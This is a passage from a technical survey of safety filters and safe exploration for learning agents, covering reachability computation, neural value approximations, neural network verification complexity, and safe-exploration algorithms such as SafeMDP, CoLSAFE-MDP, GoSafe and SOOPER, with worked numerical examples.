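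The same growth affects shields. A finite model with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, so 40 variables give about 10¹² states and 80 give about 10²⁴. On a map of 100 by 100 cells, one drone has 10⁴ possible positions, but three drones have 10¹² combinations. Leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as a parcel's destination, reduces n, but the shield still has to track the other drones' positions.

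Within this limit, faster solvers make it possible to recompute the region during operation. Engineers have usually spent minutes to hours computing a region in advance and then looked it up during operation. Weekly and Bayen's solver recomputes a three-variable region 112 times a second with 51 points per variable, and a four-variable region 61 times a second with 31 points. On a small computer for robots, the rates are 35 and 19 times a second. If a vehicle detects that its brakes can slow it at only 2 m/s² on ice, it could almost immediately move the boundary for 10 m/s from 10 m to 25 m from the wall. Weekly and Bayen leave testing a constantly updated region in a safety filter to future work.

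The numerical scheme is proven to converge to the true V as the grid cells shrink, but on any actual grid the boundary is approximate. Weekly and Bayen checked their solver against an established one. In a standard problem with two aircraft, the two programs' unsafe regions differed by four cells out of about 11,200. In a four-variable problem, their unsafe region was initially 7.1 to 7.5 per cent smaller than the reference, because the programs handled the edges of the grid and the numerical smoothing differently. Once these settings matched, the gap fell below 1 per cent. Two careful implementations of one method can therefore disagree noticeably about which states are safe, and an unsafe region that is too small is dangerous because it leads the system to treat unsafe states as safe. Weekly and Bayen also write that they "only move the constants", so the work still grows exponentially.

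### Splitting the system or accepting a smaller region

Some systems split into subsystems that don't affect each other. Two vehicles in separate lanes, each approaching its own wall, have four state variables between them. But the joint value is the smaller of the two individual values, so two grids of 10⁴ cells can replace one of 10⁸. If twelve variables split into six independent pairs, 60,000 cells can replace 10²⁴.

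A change of coordinates can have a similar effect. Describing two aircraft by their positions in the plane and their headings takes six variables. Whether they will collide depends only on their relative position and the difference in their headings, which take three variables to describe. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) use this to get a trustworthy answer to a six-variable problem from a grid of 81³ cells, about half a million.

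These methods are less general. Two cars meeting at a junction can't each have their own grid, since the safe actions of one depend on the position and speed of the other. Ganai and colleagues list other kinds of structure that researchers have used, including dynamics that preserve order. For example, the braking vehicle is never less safe when it is farther from the wall or moving more slowly. If it is safe at 20 m and 10 m/s, it is therefore safe in every state between 20 and 30 m from the wall with speeds up to 10 m/s, and only that one state has to be checked.

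Formulas named after the mathematician Eberhard Hopf give the value at a single state without a grid, and they are efficient for linear dynamics. For nonlinear machines, researchers treat the error of a linear approximation as one more disturbance, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe region smaller.

Engineers can also choose a simple region and prove only that it works. Suppose they limit the vehicle to 10 m/s and keep it at least two seconds' travel from the wall at its current speed, so d ≥ 2v. Under full braking at 5 m/s², 2v falls by 10 m every second, while d falls by v, which is at most 10 m every second. The condition therefore stays true, so one line of arithmetic verifies infinitely many states. However, the vehicle must stay farther from the wall than braking requires. At 10 m/s it must keep 20 m away when 10 m would be enough, and at 5 m/s it must keep 10 m away when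 2.5 m would be enough.

A part of the maximal safe set isn't automatically a safe region, though. For example, a one-second rule, d ≥ v, allows only safe states at speeds up to 10 m/s, because the vehicle can stop within v metres. Yet a vehicle that brakes fully from 10 m and 10 m/s is at 9.03 m and 9.5 m/s a tenth of a second later, which breaks the rule. A filter enforcing the rule would have no permitted action at that point, even though full braking would stop the vehicle in time.

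Simulating the fallback at run time, as model predictive shielding does, removes the need to describe the safe region, but a state then counts as safe only if that fallback succeeds from it.

### Neural approximations and their errors

A neural network can store an approximation of V far more compactly than a grid. For a drone with 13 variables, Givens and colleagues use networks with fewer than a million weights, while a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10²⁶ cells. They build on DeepReach, a 2021 method by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin that trains a network without being given the correct values of V. DeepReach picks random states and times, computes how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce this error, called the residual.

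The residual never reaches zero everywhere, so the network's estimate of V contains errors. Overestimating V makes the network classify some unsafe states as safe, while underestimating it only makes the region smaller than necessary. DeepReach penalises both errors equally, so on the six-variable two-aircraft problem its estimate of V was too high at roughly half of the tested states.

ConDR is deliberately lopsided. If τ is the time remaining and N the output of the network, the learned value is

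V(τ, x) = ℓ(x) − τ · softplus(N(τ, x)).

The softplus function is always positive, so the learned value can't exceed the present margin, whatever the weights are. Training then pushes the residual below −ε, where ε is a chosen safety margin, and a further term keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this shifted problem lies between V − ετ and V, so it never classifies an unsafe state as safe. With ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, it underestimates V by at most 0.02, compared with a collision radius of 0.25.

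The proof applies to the exact solution, which the trained network only approximates. In the six-variable problem, the network's value was at or below the true value at 99 per cent of states. The network misclassified 0.06 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2 per cent for DeepReach, and 0.65 per cent of the safe states as unsafe, about twice DeepReach's rate.

Both methods were less impressive as filters. Givens and colleagues started the six-variable simulation from states that the grid solution had shown to be safe, with an opponent trained to cause collisions. Collisions occurred in 16 per cent of runs without a filter, 9.8 per cent with DeepReach and 7.8 per cent with ConDR. When the opponent flew a simpler pursuit in the three-variable version, ConDR had no collisions and DeepReach had collisions in 4.6 per cent of runs. For the 13-variable drone, ConDR lowered the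 rate from 8.5 to 5.2 per cent, though nobody can compute the true safe region and collisions may have been unavoidable from some starting states. These measured results fall far short of the guarantee that the exact method would give.

Givens and colleagues also calculated a statistical bound on the residual. If the residual is at most δ everywhere, raising the safety threshold by δ times the horizon restores the guarantee. To estimate δ, they sampled 200,000 combinations of state and time. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that the residual is below their δ on 99 per cent of the sampled domain. The residual could exceed δ on the remaining 1 per cent, which may contain the states that matter most, so the bound falls short of a proof.

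Whether an average over states is a good measure of safety is a real question, because a filter acts at the boundary of the region. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, looked there specifically. Their method divides the horizon into thin slices of time and solves them one after another, starting from the end. Each slice is the unique solution of an equation that the computer can solve by repetition, with every round multiplying the remaining error by at most

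β = Δt_time / (Δt_space + Δt_time),

where the two Δt's are the lengths of the steps used to approximate changes in time and along the system's motion. With equal steps β is one half, so ten rounds reduce the error about a thousandfold. Other learning methods get this stability by discounting the future, which changes the problem slightly. Lee and colleagues prove that their scheme, solved exactly, converges to the true value as both steps shrink. Once a neural network replaces the exact solution of each slice, the accuracy is again something they measured.

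On a simple model of a drone moving vertically, 0.06 per cent of the states that Contract2Reach classified as safe failed, compared with 1.4 per cent for the strongest competing method, a variant of DeepReach trained with simulated rescue plans. On a system with 40 variables, the DeepReach variant did better by this measure, at 0.25 per cent against 3.0 per cent. But when Lee and colleagues took 100 two-dimensional slices through that system's state space, the DeepReach variant's boundary had the wrong number of separate curves in 72 slices, compared with 27 for Contract2Reach. In some slices the DeepReach variant had no boundary. Such slices take up so little of a 40-dimensional space that random samples almost never land on them. Even splitting each variable's range in half gives about 10¹² compartments, and a million samples can reach at most one in a million of them.

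One remedy is to sample near the boundary. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, derive equations for trajectories that only just stay safe and trace them backwards in time to collect training states. The filter they trained this way for a race car with eight state variables takes about 3 milliseconds per decision. In their experiments, this method led to fewer failures and a more accurate boundary than uniform sampling, but the filter has not been proven safe.

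### Eighty variables and sixteen thousand pixels

Of these methods, the one by Feng and colleagues handles the most variables. It also trains backwards in time, in windows, freezing each network before starting on the earlier window. Unlike DeepReach, it doesn't need accurate slopes of V, which networks often get wrong near sharp corners. It tries the highest and lowest setting of each control and disturbance, finds which gives the better next value for that player, and trains a policy network to copy the choice. For the class of machines Feng and colleagues consider, the best action in continuous time is always at one of these extremes. This is only approximately true in discrete steps, so the method doesn't converge to the exact answer.

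They tested it on a network with one uncontrolled "publisher" and many controlled "subscribers", in versions with 40 and 80 variables. The learned function had to determine whether the system could reach a target from a given state. Among states from which the target was unreachable, it wrongly classed 2.3 per cent as able to reach it at 40 variables and 2.1 per cent at 80. These errors could be measured against a known solution only because the system splits into small parts. The test shows that the training still works with 80 inputs, but it is much weaker evidence of accuracy in a system where 80 variables all influence one another. For such a system, there would usually be no known solution to compare with.

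Feng and colleagues statistically certified 3.65 per cent of the state space for a 13-variable drone flying through a gate. The failure rate inside that region is at most 1 per cent, with a one in ten billion chance that the certificate is wrong. Two competing methods produced no region that passed. The certified share is small mainly because failure is unavoidable from most randomly chosen states, and the learned policy succeeded from only 4.8 per cent of them. About a fifth of the states where it succeeded were outside the region that the learned function classified as safe.

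The tiny chance of error is separate from the 1 per cent failure rate. In another test, where two cars had to pass each other at a bottleneck, the certificate covered all the typical starting states, but 286 of 100,000 test runs still failed, well within the permitted 1 per cent. The bound also depends on how the test states were drawn, and a learning agent doesn't visit states at random. If a faster route runs through the part of the region where the certificate is wrong, the agent has a reason to go there often.

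The racing experiment had the largest input. A model race car received a 128 by 128 pixel overhead picture of the nearby track, plus its speed and a few other readings, so the value network had more than 16,000 inputs. Feng and colleagues trained it on 20 tracks in about an hour. In 50 simulated trials of 40 seconds, the filtered car never hit the edge, on familiar tracks or new ones, and averaged more than 9 m/s against a maximum of 10. Without the filter, about half the trials ended in a collision. A small physical car then completed ten laps of a new track without a collision; without the filter, it had hit something three times in its first lap. The simulated result is a measured success rate, and 50 trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

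The 16,000 inputs also overstate the size of the problem. The car's motion involves only a handful of variables, and real tracks produce a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. A network can exploit that regularity, while a grid over the pixels would have to include every possible picture, most of which are noise. Ganai and colleagues list earlier methods that learned from laser scans with up to 112 dimensions, and the same caution applies to them. Size is more conventionally measured by the number of variables in the machine itself. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) reports tests of neural barrier functions with up to 16 such variables.

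### Proving something about a learned network

The obvious way to close the gap is to prove that the learned region is a safe region. This requires showing that no state in it is a failure, and that from every state in it the fallback's action leads back into it under every permitted disturbance. If networks represent the region and the fallback, this means checking whether any input from a given set makes the networks produce an output from a forbidden set.

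For networks built from ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z, this question is NP-complete. A proposed "yes" answer is easy to check, but no known algorithm is fast on every network, and finding one would prove P = NP. Katz and colleagues first presented the result. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof.

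The difficulty comes from the kink in each neuron, which is either inactive and outputs zero or active and passes its input on. Once we fix which neurons are active, the whole network is linear, and a linear program can answer the question quickly. But n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, so checking them all takes about a million linear programs for 20 neurons and about 10⁹⁰ for 300.

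To show that a cleverer method can't always avoid this, Sälzer and Lange turn logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles ask whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, a standard NP-complete problem. A network accepts any real number as input, so they need a way to force each input x to be 0 or 1. Two neurons suffice:

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½.

This z is zero only if x is 0 or 1. Other neurons represent "not", "or" and "and", so the network can reach a particular output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking all networks would therefore also solve all such puzzles quickly. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

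Some variants are harder still. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result that the problem is PSPACE-hard for networks with rounded, low-precision numbers, and computer scientists believe PSPACE is larger than NP. For some networks that operate on graphs, no algorithm can solve the problem in every case.

Verification tools exist nonetheless, and there is a yearly competition for them. In July 2026, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues ranked 13 of them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and running out of time scored zero. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a range of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to decide the question, it splits the problem into cases, such as a certain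 neuron being active or inactive, and tries again on each. Over a narrow range of inputs, many neurons are always active or always inactive, so the tool doesn't have to check most of the 2ⁿ patterns.

Ladner and colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem. A typical task in the competition concerns small changes to one image, whereas a safety certificate has to cover every state in the region. The tools also mostly assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, so a network may behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must meet the specification exactly. If its output does so only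 within a small tolerance, the tool still earns full points, but the organisers don't penalise another tool for proving the property. Borderline cases can still depend on which software runs the network.

### Must verification lag behind capability?

These results suggest a general argument that verification must fall further behind as systems become more capable, because such systems use larger networks and act in richer environments, and the computation verification needs grows exponentially with both. The evidence from 2026 partly fits this argument. Grid solutions are still practical only for about six variables, but learned approximations work on 80.

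But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so the network an engineer has built may still be easy to check. Sälzer and Lange also prove that checking takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, however many other neurons the network has. Engineers can keep the network that defines the region small, or train it so that the bounds are tight, and discard it if the check is inconclusive.

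The curse of dimensionality comes from dividing the state space into a grid. The 80-variable network of publishers and subscribers has an exact solution, and the two-second rule for the vehicle takes one line to verify, because in both cases the structure of the problem makes it unnecessary to list the states. A thousand vehicles in separate lanes have 2,000 state variables, but each vehicle can be verified separately, so the work is at most a thousand times that for one vehicle.

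The work of computing the safe region depends on how many variables affect safety and how strongly they interact. The size of the agent's network also doesn't affect it, because a safety filter's proof doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so a more capable agent in the same warehouse needs the same filter.

The argument is stronger when greater capability means entering situations where many things interact, such as a robot handling loose objects in a crowded kitchen. In these situations the variables can't be treated separately, simple regions tend to be too small to work in, and learned methods also have problems. Feng and colleagues note that their method samples the entire state space during training, which scales poorly to tasks with many variables and a lot of physical contact. For such tasks, verifying the maximal safe set may remain infeasible for a long time. Verifying a smaller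 region may still be feasible, but its usefulness depends on how much of the task fits inside it.

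## Enlarging the safe region by exploration

The methods described so far require engineers to know which states are failures before the agent starts. A rover on Mars may have only a coarse map, so nobody can tell beforehand which slopes are too steep for it. It can still start from a safe seed, a small set of states that engineers know to be safe, and use measurements to certify the states around it. The certified region then grows as the rover works.

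### The ability to return

A rover may be able to drive safely down a slope but unable to climb back up. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, based their definition of safety on this problem. Most exploration algorithms assumed that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually undo every mistake, which is false for mistakes such as crashing a helicopter. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call a policy safe if, whenever the operator stops it, some return policy would bring the agent home with at least a chosen probability.

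The agent has to use the same return policy whichever version of the world is real, because it doesn't know which one is. Suppose the way back from a valley is either the upper path or the lower path, with equal probability, and the wrong one leaves the agent stuck. A route home exists in both cases, but entering the valley is unsafe because the agent doesn't know which route to take.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, as is verifying a ReLU network. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replaced the safety condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. It uses the average of the possible worlds and subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move.

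For example, suppose the only way back is over a ledge that the rover has a 0.8 probability of being able to climb. If the ledge is too high, trying again won't help. But in the average world, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so the rover would always get home eventually. The penalty that corrects this mistake is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The rover needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the penalty lowers the calculated probability of return from 1 to 0.6. The true probability is 0.8, so the method is safe but overestimates the risk of not returning by a factor of two.

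In a simulation of 2 square kilometres of Mars, based on real terrain data, an explorer without the safety condition soon got stuck in a crater. One that required a 98 per cent chance of return learned more than twice as much about the terrain, measured by the reduction in uncertainty (entropy), and one that required only 70 per cent learned about eleven times as much. The condition improved exploration here because a rover can't learn anything more once it is stuck.

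### SafeOpt and SafeMDP

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, introduced the step-by-step expansion that later methods use. It searches for the best setting of a machine or treatment while trying only settings it has certified as safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have applied SafeOpt and its variants to robot controllers and automated deep brain stimulation.

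SafeOpt models the unknown safety function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After some measurements, the model provides a safety estimate and its uncertainty for every setting, including untried ones. SafeOpt may jump from any certified setting to any other, but a rover has to drive between places, so a safe place is useful only if a safe path leads to it and another leads back.

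Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, added these requirements in an algorithm called SafeMDP. They also defined the most that any algorithm can hope to certify. Start with the seed and add every state that

- must be safe, given measurements of the current set accurate to within ε;
- the agent can reach in one step from the current set;
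- allows a return to the current set through states that must also be safe.

Repeating this until nothing changes gives the largest region that an agent can certify without risking a visit to an unsafe state. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeMDP finds this whole region in a finite number of measurements and never enters an unsafe state.

In a simulation, a rover explored an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, with a crater that it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck early on. Another version kept both safety conditions but didn't look for measurements likely to enlarge the safe region, and it explored only a small part of the area.

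### One step of expansion

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps this structure but replaces the Gaussian process with a much simpler estimate. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, assumes a finite set of states and known, deterministic moves. Each state s has an unknown safety value g(s), which must be at least a threshold h, and the agent gets a noisy measurement of g at each state it visits.

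In the simplest version, the estimate for a state is the average of all measurements taken within a distance λ of it. If there are n of these, the true value lies within β of the average, where

β = Lλ + (σ/n) · √(1 + n) · √(2 ln((2|S|/δ) · √(1 + n))).

L is the Lipschitz constant (the most g can change per unit of distance), σ describes the size of the noise, and |S| is the number of states. The first term allows for nearby states having different values, and the second allows for noise. Only the second shrinks as measurements accumulate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals are correct for every state at every time.

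The Lipschitz constant also lets the agent certify a state before visiting it. If l(s′) is the lower end of the interval for a certified state s′, another state s passes when

l(s′) − L · (distance from s to s′) ≥ h.

On a test grid of 20 by 20 cells, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1. This λ covers two cells in each direction, so neighbouring cells are about half a unit apart. Guaranteed safety therefore drops by 0.04 one cell away and by about 0.057 one cell away diagonally. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the measurements around a certified cell A average 0.17. The table shows how the conclusion changes as more measurements come in, if the average stays the same.

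| Measurements near A | β | Lower bound for A | Cells that pass because of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | −0.163 | None |
| 10 | 0.142 | 0.028 | A only |
| 25 | 0.119 | 0.051 | A and its four direct neighbours |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.070 | The diagonal neighbours as well |

After 25 measurements, a direct neighbour B must have a safety value of at least 0.051 − 0.04 = 0.011. The algorithm then checks whether the agent can reach B in one move from the certified region and get back through cells that have also passed. If the agent can step from A to B and back, B joins the region. But if B is at the bottom of a drop and its only exits lead to cells that haven't passed, the algorithm leaves it out, no matter how safe B itself is.

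Murali and colleagues call the resulting set the pessimistic safe set, and the agent may travel only inside it. They also compute an optimistic safe set from the upper end of each interval. With 25 measurements, the upper bound for A is 0.289. Since 0.289 − 0.08 × 3.6 is about zero, cells up to 3.6 units away, or about seven cells, could still turn out to be safe. Cells outside the optimistic set are almost certainly unsafe, so the agent need not investigate them.

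To choose where to measure next, the algorithm lists the certified cells from which one move leads to a cell in the optimistic set but not yet in the pessimistic set. It picks the listed cell with the widest interval and sends the agent there by the shortest certified path. If A has 25 measurements and another edge cell has 10, the agent goes to the other cell, because its interval is 0.284 wide and A's is 0.238. Exploration ends when every interval in the certified region is narrow enough. The agent then looks for the policy that earns the most reward inside that region.

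The constant term Lλ makes the algorithm cautious even with unlimited data. In this example, the average at a cell must exceed the threshold by at least 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12 before the cell can certify a direct neighbour. Ground that is safe by a smaller margin can stay off limits permanently. Murali and colleagues suggest adapting λ or using a separate Lipschitz constant for each area to reduce this loss.

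### Computation, measurements and results on Mars

A Gaussian process compares every pair of measurements. The standard update takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. CoLSAFE-MDP instead stores a few running totals for each cell. A new measurement changes the totals only for cells within distance λ, so the update time does not grow with the number of measurements.

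The number of moves is a separate cost. Murali and colleagues prove that exploration ends after at most

D · |S| · N

moves, where D is the longest of the shortest paths between two certified cells and N is the number of measurements that make an interval narrow enough. To bring β down to 0.12 on the test grid, N is 24. If the whole grid is open, D is 38, which gives a limit of about 365,000 moves. A similar map with a million cells has a limit of about 80 billion, and every additional state variable multiplies the number of states again. These limits are very loose because each measurement also informs the surrounding cells, but they show that the agent has to cover the state space physically, which no faster computer can do for it.

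The guarantee on reward is loose too. The final policy's return is within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of that of the best policy inside the safe region, where β̄ is the chosen limit on β and γ is the discount factor. With β̄ = 0.12 and γ = 0.99, the discount factor Murali and colleagues used, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 24, when the highest possible return is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A more realistic test compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP on a 40 by 40 grid of real Martian terrain in which a sixth of the cells were too steep. SNO-MDP, a Gaussian-process method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020), is designed to expand the safe region first and then optimise the reward.

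| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

Murali and colleagues conclude that their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states, but that ratio is hard to interpret. Only about 1,330 of the grid's 1,600 cells are safe, so 1,979 can't be a count of different cells. The version of SNO-MDP they used is also designed to stop expanding early, once the best policy it can find heads into the certified region. The difference in computing time is more convincing, and it agrees with the results on the smaller grid, where neither method had violations and both reached similar rewards. CoLSAFE-MDP did need more measurements there, which would matter on a real rover if driving takes longer than computing.

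### Safe regions that the agent never finds

Expansion from a seed can't cross an unsafe gap. If the Lipschitz rule certifies a cell five units from A, it also certifies every cell closer to A, so no unsafe strip can lie between A and that cell. A second plateau on the far side of a ravine therefore stays uncertified unless a safe path leads around the ravine, even if the plateau is safe and has the highest rewards on the map.

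Better measurements don't remove this limit. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) state that it is generally impossible to find the best safe setting overall without ever trying an unsafe one. They aim instead for the best setting an algorithm can reach from the seed. For machines with continuous motion, *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) similarly proves complete exploration only of the states the agent can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy.

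The unsafe gap may separate safe policies instead of safe places. Suppose a controller has two adjustable gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to errors. Low gains might balance a pole well and high gains even better, while all gains in between let it fall. SafeOpt, starting from the low gains, would never try the high ones. But bad gains don't make the pole fall immediately, so there is time to intervene.

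*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses that time. It first runs SafeOpt around the known controller. It then tries safe controllers from different starting positions and records the states from which each one can keep the system safe, so that they can serve as fallbacks. Finally, it tries gains from anywhere in the permitted range. If the system reaches the edge of the recorded region, a fallback that works there takes over. GoSafe thus learns its own safety filter from data and uses it to try policies that may be unsafe.

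Baumann and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a motor-driven rotating arm. After 20 trials with SafeOpt and 100 more to map the safe states, GoSafe began searching globally. The fallback interrupted most of the global search trials, but the method eventually found a second safe region with a controller slightly better than SafeOpt's, and the pole never fell. A competing method that allows failures during the search found a similar controller in 28 and 18 trials, but the pole fell ten times in one run and seven in the other. Avoiding these failures took well over 100 extra trials.

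GoSafe can still miss the best policy. The proof that it finds the best policy assumes that this policy keeps the system away from the edge of the region where a known fallback works. If a fast manoeuvre would briefly take the system outside that region, the fallback interrupts it every time, so GoSafe never learns that the manoeuvre would have succeeded.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (May 2026) draw many possible models of how the machine moves and accept a policy only if its expected cost stays below a limit, with some margin, in all of them. Their theorem guarantees that the policy also meets the limit on the real machine if at least one model is close to the truth. The number of models the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, although far fewer were enough in practice.

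Under their theorem, the final policy is nearly as good as any policy in the component connected to the initial safe policies. Two policies are connected if the agent could change one gradually into the other without passing through a policy that breaks the limit or comes too close to it. Two groups of safe policies may be joined only by policies that barely meet the limit, so a large safety margin can separate them. A smaller margin can reconnect them, but it requires more data and more sampled models. The theorem gives no guarantee about how the final policy compares with policies outside the connected component.

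### Starting from a cautious policy

For a complicated robot, a safe policy is often easier to obtain than a list of safe states. Engineers can train a cautious policy in a simulator or from old recordings. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (January 2026), Wendl, As and colleagues use such a policy, which they call the prior policy, as the fallback in an algorithm called SOOPER.

SOOPER limits the expected total cost of an episode, so its guarantee holds on average, as in constrained Markov decision processes. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the prior. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10 and the estimate is 12. The total is 22, which is within the limit, so the agent may act. If the action leads somewhere poorly understood, a penalty for uncertainty might raise the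 estimate to 16. The total would then be 26, and the prior would take over.

The agent learns mostly in simulation, using a model built from the real data. A simulated episode ends where the prior would take over in reality, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would have earned from there. If the prior would earn 50 by driving slowly around an obstacle, and a faster route would earn 80 without triggering the prior, the agent has a reason to find the faster route. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the agent to collect data that reduces the uncertainty penalty, so the prior needs to intervene less often.

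This removes the separate exploration phase of CoLSAFE-MDP and SNO-MDP, during which the agent may earn very little. Wendl and colleagues measure the difference by regret, the reward lost relative to the best safe policy, added up over all N episodes. They prove that with high probability it grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

apart from a constant factor. Γ describes how much there is to learn about the machine's motion and itself grows slowly with N if that motion is smooth. If Γ stayed constant, a hundred times as many episodes would mean only ten times as much total regret, so the average loss per episode would fall by a factor of ten.

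The guarantee compares SOOPER with the best safe policy overall, not just the best one within a connected component. This stronger guarantee is possible because SOOPER, like GoSafe, can start a policy that it hasn't certified and interrupt it later. This requires the prior to be dependable in every state, including those it would never visit on its own. For example, a prior that drives well but can't recover from a skid would not be enough if the best policy involves skidding.

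Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the prior came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five, and it matched or outperformed every other method that did so. It also stayed within the limit when the agent had to swing up a pole using only camera images, and when the prior came from two million recorded steps.

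The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands a second, and its motors and position measurements had delays. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the prior policy and kept the measured cost within the limit. These experiments used a group of neural networks and treated their disagreement as the uncertainty. The theorem assumes that this uncertainty is correct, but Wendl and colleagues checked this only by experiment. They also acknowledge that the theory doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids particular states with high probability, and that it requires a reset after each episode.

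### When the assumptions fail

All these methods infer the safety of untried states or policies from data about others, so they need some limit on how quickly things can change. For CoLSAFE-MDP, this limit is the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the true constant in the example above is 0.2 instead of 0.08. After 25 measurements averaging 0.17, the correct value of β is 0.239, and even cell A might be unsafe. The algorithm would still certify A's neighbours, whose true values could be as low as −0.17.

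Too high a value instead restricts the region's growth. If engineers choose 0.2 as a precaution when 0.08 is correct, the average has to exceed the threshold by 0.30 before the region can grow by one cell. On ground where the measurements average 0.17, the agent would never leave its seed.

SafeOpt and most methods based on Gaussian processes also need an upper bound on the function's norm, a more abstract measure of the function's roughness. Fiedler and colleagues consider this bound very hard to derive from practical knowledge. In their experiments, an invalid bound led to significant safety violations. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they depend on this bound.

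Researchers have tried to avoid this problem in two ways. *PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimate the norm from data. Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, and Murali and colleagues also do without the norm. Murali and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant can be more intuitive to estimate than the norm, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* describes the two as similarly difficult to estimate. In their Mars test, Murali and colleagues kept the Lipschitz constant from the artificial grid, so the absence of violations doesn't show that the constant was right for the terrain.

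The uncertainty must also be calibrated, meaning that the intervals contain the true values as often as the proof requires. As of 2024, Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used intervals wide enough for the proof. In the Mars simulation, for example, the formula in the SafeMDP proof would have made the intervals hundreds of times wider than the ones Turchetta and colleagues used, and the rover would hardly have moved. Turchetta and colleagues instead chose a fixed width that was meant to make each step safe, without covering the combined risk of all the steps. Newer formulas have largely solved the problem of excessive width, since they give valid intervals only slightly wider than those from the usual shortcuts, but they still depend on a correct bound on the norm.

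SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP assume that each move has one known result, but a real rover may skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to random moves with known probabilities. In the version for finite maps, a state counts as safe only if the robot can reach it from the certified region without risk of landing somewhere unsafe, and is then sure to get back to the seed without leaving safe ground. A narrow ledge that passes this test for a precise rover may fail it for one that sometimes slides sideways.

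An unsafe seed state undermines the safety argument, because the proof for each new state relies on the states certified before it. CoLSAFE-MDP can't correct this mistake, because it initially sets every seed state's lower bound to the threshold and never reduces a lower bound afterwards, whatever the agent measures. For the same reason, the certified region never shrinks. A cell that passed because of one bad interval stays in the region, and so does a slope that was firm when the rover measured it but later became loose.

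## What confinement costs in achievable performance

Even when exploration goes well, the certified region can stop growing before it includes all the safe, rewarding states, and the agent then earns less reward than it safely could. A confined agent may also earn less because the most rewarding behaviour is dangerous or because it is still learning. Better verification would not reduce either of these last two losses, so they must be distinguished from the first to understand how confinement affects performance.

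### Three sources of lost reward

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 10 for a delivery. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery k steps away is worth 10 × 0.9ᵏ at the start. The quickest route crosses a walkway that robots must never enter. A side aisle is safe, but engineers have not certified it, so the robot has to go around the edge of the building.

| Behaviour | Steps | Return | Loss compared with the row above |
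|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the walkway | 3 | 7.29 | |
| Best safe route, through the side aisle | 5 | 5.90 | 1.39 |
| Best certified route, around the edge | 9 | 3.87 | 2.03 |
| Robot that is still learning | 12 | 2.82 | 1.05 |

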